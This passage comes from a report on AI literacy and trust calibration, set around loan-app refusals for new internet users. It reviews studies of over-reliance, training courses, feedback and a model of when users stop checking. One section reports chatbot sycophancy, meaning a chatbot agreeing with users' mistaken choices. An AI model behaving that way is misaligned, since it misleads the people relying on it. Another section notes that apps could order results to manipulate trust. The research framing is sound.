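Telling people to take their time may not solve the problem. Pupils who took longer over their decisions adopted fewer wrong answers but also ignored more correct ones. When pupils rejected a wrong answer, they went on to solve the puzzle only about a third of the time.

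Wariness has different consequences in lending, however. In Puppart and Aru's study, a pupil who ignored a correct answer from ChatGPT was certain to get the puzzle wrong, because that answer was removed from the remaining options. A loan applicant who contests a justified refusal loses only the time and money spent contesting it.

In the invented loan example, the app refuses 100 people wrongly and 240 rightly. Suppose a course raises the share who contest from 20% to 40% in both groups. Another 20 wrongly refused people and 48 rightly refused people would ask for a review. If reviews correct half of these wrongful refusals, ten more people get a loan worth 2,000 rupees to each of them, a total gain of 20,000 rupees. The 68 extra requests cost applicants 6,800 rupees. So even a course that doesn't help people recognise wrongful refusals would benefit refused applicants as a group if it led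 more of them to contest and the lender took reviews seriously.

### A two-hour workshop in a French school

A longer course had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how chatbots generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then practised in small groups by predicting whether a chatbot would answer a question well, trying it, judging the answer and improving the question if necessary.

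Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot. The researchers had left important information out of half of these questions without telling the pupils.

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% for the others. When they accepted one, they asked the chatbot a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Their final answers scored slightly higher, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

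The workshop pupils still accepted 74.4% of the complete questions, not reliably fewer than the 79.2% accepted by the other pupils. But when Clerc and colleagues calculated how well each pupil distinguished complete questions from incomplete ones, the workshop group's advantage was not statistically significant.

The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so a better teacher or stronger science pupils could explain part of the difference. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less motivated than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was.

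### Training adults

One experiment with adults suggests that people who know least about a task may benefit least from training. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, randomly assigned people to different tutorials before they made decisions with a machine-learning model's help. An interactive tutorial about the specific model reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task themselves. None of the tutorials changed how much the weaker participants relied on the model.

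This result is discouraging for new internet users. To recognise a wrongful loan refusal, an applicant needs some idea of both what a lender should consider and how AI works. A first-time borrower may have neither, and a general course on AI teaches only how AI works.

Another experiment with adults concerns sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users too readily. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) recruited 60 adults with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their usefulness in a survival situation, discussed the ranking with a chatbot and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

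All 60 participants watched a short video about AI and its tendency to agree with users. A second video gave 28 of them, chosen at random, five general tips for writing requests. The other 32 learned five ways to avoid empty agreement, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the request and asking for criticism and evidence.

After the second kind of training, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat a user's mistake at exactly the same place in the ranking. But it included users' mistaken choices about as often as before, and the final rankings did not become significantly more accurate in either group. Because everyone got the general lesson, the experiment can't show how either group would have done without training.

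Participants who started with worse rankings got worse advice. A loan applicant who has been refused and asks a chatbot for help could have the same problem. Someone who writes "I must have filled in the form wrongly, how do I fix it?" may get a list of common typing mistakes and no suggestion that the lender's model was at fault.

People's opinions of a course are a poor guide to its effect. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) found that people rated short tutorials on spotting fake reviews as very useful, although their performance improved only slightly. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people played the role of a language model in training. They scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), mainly because they did better on items about data, concepts and programming. They did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising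 when an AI was trying to persuade them. In the French school, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking were not reliably linked to how they used the chatbot.

### Why the results differ

The French workshop was about 30 times as long as the Estonian text, but length can't be the whole explanation. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which Chiang and Yin warned people that a model does worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. That short warning reduced over-reliance, perhaps because it told people when to be careful instead of telling them to be careful in general.

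Practice may matter more than a programme's length. The French pupils judged answers and dealt with bad ones, while the Estonian pupils only read about mistakes. But the participants in He and colleagues' debugging exercise also practised, and afterwards they followed the AI less often without getting better at judging when to follow it, possibly because the exercise showed them so many of its mistakes early on. To avoid this, a course for loan applicants should use a realistic mix of right and wrong decisions.

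The trials also measured different things. French pupils could tell that a suggested question was incomplete by comparing it with the exercise sheet, while Estonian pupils had to work through a puzzle to know that ChatGPT's answer was wrong. Loan applicants are closer to the Estonian pupils, but they can't work out whether a decision is wrong because the lender doesn't show them the records they would need.

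The evidence for longer courses with practice comes mainly from the French study, which did not assign pupils at random. It is a good reason to try such courses, but it is too weak to show that they work. The study also measured behaviour after two days, and nobody knows how much of the effect would last for months.

### Willingness to use AI and overconfidence with it

Supporters of AI education often expect it to make people keener on AI. In four surveys reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), between 64% and 74% of respondents also predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with more AI knowledge.

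Tully and colleagues mostly found the opposite. In one of their seven studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and rated how willing they were to use AI for four writing assignments. Willingness was about half a point lower on a five-point scale for every ten extra correct answers. Across 27 countries, people were also more receptive to AI where fewer people had AI skills, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy.

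Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. They feel awe when it writes a poem or predicts whether a joke is funny, while people who know about pattern-matching are less impressed. Advertisers can exploit this. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) notes that stressing the "magic" of AI may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do.

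People can be receptive to AI without over-trusting it, though. Those who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they thought it less capable and feared its effects on humanity more. A course that taught them the true error rate might not change their enthusiasm, because it didn't come from a high opinion of AI's accuracy.

The pattern also reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotion or humour, where people who knew more about AI were more willing to let it do the work. People could see loan approval as either kind of task. The Indian interviewees who thought of AI as fixed rules applied to documents probably saw loan approval as mechanical, in which case learning more about AI could make borrowers more willing to accept its decisions.

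People who know a lot about AI can also misjudge their performance with it. For *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The researchers got the same results in a second study with 452 people.

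These findings are compatible because someone can be sceptical about using AI for a poem and still be too sure of an answer they worked out with it. A course could conceivably make people both less keen on AI and too confident that they can catch its mistakes. But both sets of results are correlations, and people who choose to learn about AI differ from others in many ways, so the results can't show what would happen if a village health worker or a tailor took a course.

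A study of 432 American undergraduates gives another reason to doubt that knowledge alone improves judgement. In *Trust and Reliance on AI in Education*, Pitts, Rani and Mildort (2026) gave the students 14 programming problems with advice from an AI assistant. The advice was misleading on six of the problems. Students followed 86% of the misleading advice and rejected only 2.4% of the correct advice. They were right to follow or reject the advice 62% of the time, barely better than the 57% they would have scored by always following it.

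How much students thought they knew about AI had almost no correlation with how well they made these choices (r = 0.03). Among students who had little trust in the assistant, those who rated their knowledge highly did somewhat better, but this advantage disappeared among students who trusted it a lot. Knowing more about AI may therefore make little difference for people who already trust it. However, students rated their own knowledge, so the ratings could reflect confidence as much as knowledge.

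### Whether teaching puts the burden on the borrower

Even a successful course leaves borrowers to catch the lender's mistakes. Critics can fairly argue that the lender should catch them instead, since it has the data, earns money from the model and can correct many errors at once.

A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the invented example each spend two hours on a course, and an hour of their time is worth 50 rupees. The course then costs them 100,000 rupees in time. If it doubles the share of refused people who contest, as in the earlier calculation, it leads to ten more corrections, at 10,000 rupees each. The lender could review every refusal for 20,400 rupees and correct 50 errors, at about 400 rupees each. If people use the course for only one loan decision, each correction therefore costs about 25 times as much as it would through review.

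Some researchers who study AI training share this doubt. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that teaching people about AI and how to write requests may not be enough, and they also call for changes to the systems. Robin Welsch, one of Fernandes's co-authors, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well.

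The objection is weaker when no responsible lender can take on the burden. An unlicensed loan app won't review its refusals, and neither will a fraudster who uses AI to imitate a bank. General knowledge also helps with many decisions, so if a two-hour course helped someone with 20 of them, it would cost about five rupees per decision. And applicants can't use a right to human review if they have never heard of it.

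Programmes could also reduce the burden by teaching a few people well instead of everyone briefly. Internet Saathi relied on local women whom their neighbours could ask for help. A similar helper could learn how loan apps decide, keep the review numbers of the common lenders and sit with a refused applicant while she calls. Training 20 helpers for 20 hours each would take 400 hours of learners' time, while giving 1,000 people a two-hour course would take 2,000. Borrowers might transfer their trust to the helper, as the tailor did with her shopkeeper, so helpers should not earn commission from lenders.

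Education of any kind shouldn't reduce what lenders owe their customers. If lenders could use a course to justify reviewing fewer loan refusals, borrowers would lose more than they gained unless they became much better at spotting errors than anyone in these trials.

### A trial with new internet users

None of these experiments tested new internet users on decisions about themselves. A better trial would recruit adults who first went online within the past two years, whether or not they had heard of AI. Researchers would randomly assign whole villages to courses, because neighbours talk to each other.

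In some villages, people would practise with loan decisions, a realistic share of which would be wrong, and learn how to ask for a review. In others, they would learn facts about AI. A comparison group would learn an unrelated skill, such as making mobile payments. All the lessons would be in the local language and rely on speech and pictures. If the practice group did better than the facts group, practice would be the likely reason, since both courses would be the same length.

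Six months later, an assessor who didn't know which course each person had taken would give everyone the same test on a realistic loan app. The test would include six refusals, two of them wrong. Participants would pay 20 rupees for each refusal they contested, out of a fee they had already received, and would get 50 for each wrong one they overturned. Contesting all six would cost 120 rupees and return 100, so participants would have a reason to choose carefully.

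The researchers would count wrongful and justified refusals separately. Suppose the comparison group contests 20% of each. If the practice group contests 40% of the wrongful refusals and 20% of the justified ones, the course has improved judgement. If it contests 40% of both, the course has taught people to contest refusals more often, which may still be useful where reviews are cheap and fair.

If everyone acted independently, the researchers would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of wrongful refusals that people contest. But people in the same village tend to behave alike. With 20 participants per village and a correlation of 0.05 between neighbours, each group would need 290 × (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 570 people, from 29 villages. Each course would therefore need many more people than took part in the trials with pupils,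 but far fewer than a national programme teaches.

A test with small sums of money can't fully reproduce the pressure of needing a loan, so the researchers should also follow participants' real applications, with their consent, and record which refusals they contest. A partner lender could offer small test loans to everyone it had refused, whether or not they contested the decision, and see who repaid. The course might also change who applies, so the researchers would have to compare applications, loans and debts among everyone they had taught, not just those refused.

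The trial could also test the objection about burden. In the realistic app, a random half of each group could request a review by pressing one button, while the other half would have to call a helpline during working hours. If the course helped only people with the button, a government would have good reason to require lenders to provide the button before the government paid for millions of lessons. If the button alone increased challenges to wrongful refusals as much as the course did, the lessons would be hard to justify as protection for borrowers.

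## Whether repeated use corrects mistaken trust

Courses and onboarding guides would matter less if people learned how far to trust a system just by using it. When a map app sends someone into a dead end, they know at once that the app was wrong, and after a few months they have a fair idea of how often this happens. Borrowers have much less chance to learn how often a loan app is wrong, because they rarely find out which of its refusals were mistakes.

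### What applicants can learn from refusals and repayments

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of college admissions. When a college rejects a student, nobody can observe how that student would have done there. Similarly, when a lender refuses a loan, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

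Approved borrowers get some feedback because they soon find out whether they can repay. In the invented loan example, 91% of the app's approvals are right but only 71% of its refusals are, so borrowers who judged the app by its approvals would wrongly conclude that it is right 91% of the time.

Each person also sees few decisions. Suppose a woman who would always repay applies four times a year, and the app wrongly refuses one in seven of her applications. She is wrongly refused about once every 21 months, so four wrongful refusals would take seven years, and the lender will probably have changed its model by then. Her refusals may also share a cause. If the app has mixed up her data with her son's because they use the same phone, it will probably do so again the next time she applies. Three refusals in a row may feel to her like three separate judgements even if the same error caused them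 all.

With so little evidence about lending, people may fall back on their experience of other technology, such as maps and payments. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment on this carry-over, in which 240 US adults used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. When people's estimate of its accuracy was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher.

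A payment app and a loan app usually come from different companies, so experience with one may have less effect on trust in the other. But the same paper describes work by Richardson and colleagues, who found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

### How self-blame turns errors into evidence of accuracy

A simple counting rule shows what a perfectly logical user would learn from experience. The rule treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of past cases, and then adds the new ones:

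estimate = (past right + new right) / (past total + new total).

Suppose a user initially believes that a system is 95% accurate, as firmly as if they had seen it get 19 of 20 cases right. The user then receives 20 decisions, four of which are wrong. What the user learns depends on how they count those four errors.

| How the user counts the four wrong decisions | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
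| Recognises all four as errors | 35 / 40 | 87.5% |
| Never learns the result and leaves them out | 35 / 36 | 97.2% |
| Blames themselves and counts all four as right | 39 / 40 | 97.5% |

The system was right in only 80% of the new cases, yet the users who missed its errors trusted it more than before. Self-blame, which several loan-app borrowers described in interviews, distorts users' estimates of how often the system is right slightly more than not knowing a decision was wrong. A lender that persuaded people to stop blaming themselves, but didn't tell them which refusals were wrong, would therefore improve their estimates very little.

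More experience widens the gap. After 100 decisions with the same error rate, the user who recognises every error estimates 99/120, or 82.5%, which is close to the truth. The user who blames themselves estimates 119/120, or 99.2%.

A stronger starting belief also slows correction. If years of successful phone payments give the 95% estimate the weight of 200 cases instead of 20, even a user who recognises all four errors lowers the estimate only to 206/220, or 93.6%.

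### How people judge a model when feedback is scarce

Lu and Yin found that when people never learn the result of a case, they judge the model by whether it agrees with them, rather than leaving the case out.

In the first of Lu and Yin's three experiments, 301 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones where people in a pilot study had been confident but often wrong. Lu and Yin made three versions of the model, each correct on 70% of these cases. One agreed with the most common human answer on 40% of them, another on 70% and the third on all of them. Participants weren't told whether any prediction was correct.

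All three versions then made identical predictions on ten harder cases. People who had worked with the most agreeable version followed it more often than those who had worked with the least agreeable one. They also thought it was more accurate, although it wasn't. The same trend appeared whether its predictions were right or wrong.

Loan applicants may also judge an app by whether its decision matches their own opinion. They presumably expect to be able to repay the loan, so they may trust the app more after an approval, even a mistaken one.

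A refusal should have the opposite effect, but perhaps only on people who are confident in their own judgment. In the third experiment, with 402 people, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were in the cases where the model agreed or disagreed with them. When the model disagreed with people on cases they were confident about, they relied on it less if they had also been confident when it agreed with them. The disagreement made no significant difference if they had mostly been unsure when it agreed. An experienced borrower who knows they always repay might therefore lose trust after a refusal, while a first-time borrower who is unsure of their own creditworthiness might not.

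The second experiment suggests that lenders may help correct mistaken trust by publishing their results. After the first 20 cases, Lu and Yin told 466 people that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. From then on, those told 80% relied on the model more than those told 50%, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect.

The effect could also harm applicants. An applicant who rightly doubts her refusal might drop her objection after hearing that the app is 84% accurate. Lu and Yin suspect that some participants who had often disagreed with a model began to doubt their own ability after learning that the model was right 80% of the time. This is another reason to give refused applicants the error rate for refusals rather than the app's overall accuracy.

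### Slow learning with complete feedback

People adjust their trust slowly even when they see every result. In the experiment with grammar, trips and pictures, participants completed ten rounds of each task. After every round they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the counting rule required. At that rate, the user who recognises all four errors in the example would lower their estimate from 95% to about 91%, instead of to the 87.5% given by the counting rule.

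Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that the average combines two kinds of response. People left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of rounds. When they did change it, they moved it nearly as far as the rule required. Bigger surprises made a change more likely, but people who already rated the AI highly were less likely to make one.

Some participants never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 rounds, although the results they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates stayed about 30 percentage points off, while the other participants reduced their average error from about 31 points to 21. Knowledge of AI did not predict who would keep the same estimate, which is another reason for caution about literacy courses.

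Participants may give the same answer even after their view has changed, because they round every estimate to the nearest ten or get tired of moving a slider after each question. Even so, if paid participants with full feedback adjust this slowly, a borrower who gets one unexplained refusal a year is unlikely to adjust any faster.

### The timing and severity of errors

Under the counting rule, an error has the same effect whenever it occurs and however serious it is. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether this holds for people. They showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. Most participants saw the AI flag one harmless image as dangerous,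 while a comparison group saw no mistakes. The mistake was either serious or minor, and it came first, last or at a random point in between.

Participants rated their trust at the end on a five-point scale. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72, among those who had seen a serious mistake on the last image, compared with 3.35 among those who had seen a minor mistake on that image. Both groups saw an AI that was right 13 times out of 14.

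The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest. Comparisons between individual groups were statistically significant only in the military setting. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no mistakes, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant. They also measured trust immediately afterwards, so a late mistake may have mattered only because people had just seen it.

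Freel and colleagues warn that designers could use the order of results to manipulate trust. A loan app could follow a refusal with an instant offer of 500 rupees, so that the session ends on a success. The borrower might then trust the app more than after a plain refusal, although the refusal was just as likely to be wrong. To detect this, a regulator would have to examine both the refusals and what the app shows people after them.

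### Studies that followed people for days or weeks

Experiments that last an hour can't show what happens after months of use. The longer studies mostly find that trust rises, but they followed people who could check at least some of the AI's work.

Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students in California before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, and again after a ten-day project with it. Average trust rose over the study. After the project, however, students stressed that a competent programmer still had to do some of the work by hand, and many said Copilot's incorrect suggestions made them trust it less. They could discover those mistakes by running the code, but someone refused a loan can't find out whether they would have repaid it.

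Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people in the US and UK for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and afterwards judged new items alone. Their accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot's help. But their accuracy on the new items they judged alone fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

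The researchers also compared what people wrote about the chatbot in the first and last sessions. They classed 14 of the 67 as "dependency developers", who had moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance. Another eight had grown more sceptical, and 18 had started out sceptical but come to trust it. These groups are not clear-cut, because the paper quotes one participant, who described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

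The study doesn't show that people came to trust the chatbot too much. Before it began, the researchers removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot got wrong, so participants had little chance to discover its weaknesses and were usually right to follow it. The study also had no group that worked without AI, so boredom or fatigue could explain part of the decline. When people judged items at the start of a session, before using the chatbot, the fall over four weeks was 6.8 points and not statistically significant. The study does suggest that some people make less effort to judge for themselves as they get used to help. Rani told MIT News that the team hopes to run similar experiments in low-resource communities.

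Other recent studies also find trust rising over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. In the three-wave survey reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), respondents saw AI as increasingly reliable, but their attitudes to its use still varied with the context, and they continued to object to it in academic theses. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI over time even though they recognised its imperfections.

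Rising trust can be justified. The experts may have learned which of the AI's faults they could work around, and chatbots have improved. Long studies can also exaggerate the rise, because disappointed people tend to leave. Of the 105 people Rani and colleagues recruited, 28 dropped out before the last session.

None of these studies followed new internet users or loan applicants. Surveys have found high trust in AI in India, but only at a single moment. Ipsos (2026) found that 63% of Indian respondents fully trusted AI to deliver without needing to verify its output, and in the global survey that Open describes, 76% of Indians were willing to trust AI, compared with 46% of people worldwide. Neither figure shows whether people become more or less trusting as they gain experience. Kapania and colleagues compared newer and more experienced internet users, but they surveyed each person only once,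 so their comparison doesn't show this either. To find out whether experience corrects mistaken trust, researchers would have to question the same borrowers repeatedly and compare their answers with the lender's error rate.

### A model of when users stop checking

People also have good reason to stop checking a system that seems to work, because checking takes time and money. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary game theory to model what happens when people stop checking. In such models, people tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others.

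In the model, users and developers interact for ten rounds. A developer offers either a safe system, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Users can pay to check what the developer did. Bashir and colleagues define trust as checking less often, so that researchers can measure it from behaviour.

Users follow one of five strategies. The table shows the average gain per round for each, using the values from Bashir and colleagues' simulations. A user gains 4 from a safe system, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and loses k for each check.

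| Strategy | With a safe system | With an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Always use it, never check | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never use it | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round and stop using it if it is unsafe | 4 − k | −0.08 − k |
| The same, but after three safe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 4 − 0.475k | −0.08 − k |
| The same, but after three unsafe rounds check only a quarter of the time | 4 − k | −0.08 − 0.475k |

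Checking every round saves the user 0.72 when the developer is unsafe, because the user stops after one bad round instead of going through ten. It therefore beats blind use only if the share of unsafe developers is greater than k / 0.72, where k is the payoff lost per check. If k is 0.1, checking every round is better when more than 14% of developers are unsafe. If k is 0.5, the threshold is 69%, and if k is 1, checking every round is never better.

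The simulations fit this pattern. When checking was a small burden on users, developers soon offered only safe systems. At a burden of 0.5, behaviour cycled: users stopped checking once developers behaved well, which let some developers take advantage, and users then became watchful again. At a burden of 1, most users at first trusted without checking, developers exploited them, and people eventually stopped using the systems.

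Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes: people avoid unsafe systems, use safe ones widely, or use unsafe ones widely. Wide use of unsafe systems can last when they are better than nothing and the penalty is smaller than the cost of making them safe. A borrower who has no other lender is in a similar position.

The model makes several assumptions that don't fit lending. It assumes that anyone who runs a check learns the truth, but a refused applicant has no way to find out whether they would have repaid. It also assumes that users discipline developers by leaving, but a lender earns nothing from the people it refuses, so it loses little if they leave. Bashir and colleagues treat all users as alike and represent regulators as a fixed penalty, and they acknowledge that they leave out cases where people see only some of the harm.

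If applicants can't check for themselves, someone else has to do it. Bashir and colleagues recommend accessible audits and independent evaluations, which make checking easier for everyone. In lending, publishing the results of test loans would do this, because each borrower would only need to read or hear one number.

### Reminding borrowers at intervals

A lender could also make up for users' missing experience by correcting their expectations at regular intervals, not only during first use. Biswas and colleagues suggest that designers test running summaries of an AI's performance and prompts to reflect, because single results often leave people's estimates unchanged.

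The counting rule shows why a summary might help. The user who blamed themselves for four errors believes the system is 97.5% accurate, and that belief carries the weight of 40 cases. Suppose the lender reports that the system got 80 of 100 similar decisions right. If the user gives each of these cases the same weight as one of their own, the estimate falls to 119/140, or 85%. If the estimate moves only half as far, it falls to about 91%. The user would need many years of applications to gather that much evidence alone. The rule can't show how much weight people would give to a lender's figures about strangers.

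A reminder every three months would mostly arrive when the borrower had nothing to decide. It makes more sense to send one when something happens that the borrower can act on. The examples below use the invented lender's figures.

| Event | Feedback from the lender | What the borrower can do |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Of every ten first-time borrowers we refused in the past six months, about four would have repaid | Ask for a review |
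| A larger credit limit | Of every 100 people we approved, nine could not repay | Keep the old limit |
| A change of model | We refused you in March. We have since changed the program, and it now makes fewer mistakes with people like you | Apply again |

When a lender changes its model, a borrower's experience with the old one becomes less relevant, even if they have seen it make 40 decisions. This is a reason to tell borrowers about the change, but lenders may retrain their models often, and most changes won't matter to a particular borrower. The lender should therefore write only when its tests show a clear change in the error rate for the borrower's group, and should write first to people whom the old model refused.

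Some borrowers could even get feedback about their own case. With an applicant's consent, a lender could check India's national credit records, which Agarwal and colleagues used in their study, a year after refusing a loan. It could then tell anyone who had repaid a similar loan elsewhere that the refusal was probably a mistake. This feedback would reach only people whom another lender had approved, who are likely to be better risks than other refused applicants, so the lender shouldn't treat their results as its overall error rate.

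People may stop noticing repeated reminders. The construction worker who presses "Allow" on every app has learned to click through messages without considering them, and a borrower who sees the same warning with every refusal may do the same. A lender could reduce this risk by sending fewer messages and including in each one a new figure and something the borrower can do immediately. None of the long-term studies tested repeated reminders, so it isn't known how quickly their effect would fade.

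Reminders may also deter people from taking credit that would help them. In the example, a warning about larger loans would reach 600 people who can repay and only 60 who can't. Suppose a good borrower who declines gives up a benefit of 2,000 rupees, and a bad one avoids 2,000 rupees in charges. The warning then does more good than harm only if it deters people who can't repay at more than ten times the rate of those who can. If it saves them from the debt spiral described earlier, which cost 9,769 rupees after three loans, the rate needs to be only about twice as high.

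A warning worded the same for everyone is unlikely to deter one group ten times as often as the other. The lender could do better by showing it only to borrowers with the signs of trouble described earlier. It could also show the warning to a random half of these borrowers with every offer and to the other half only once, then compare the two halves' debts and the number of useful loans they turned down.
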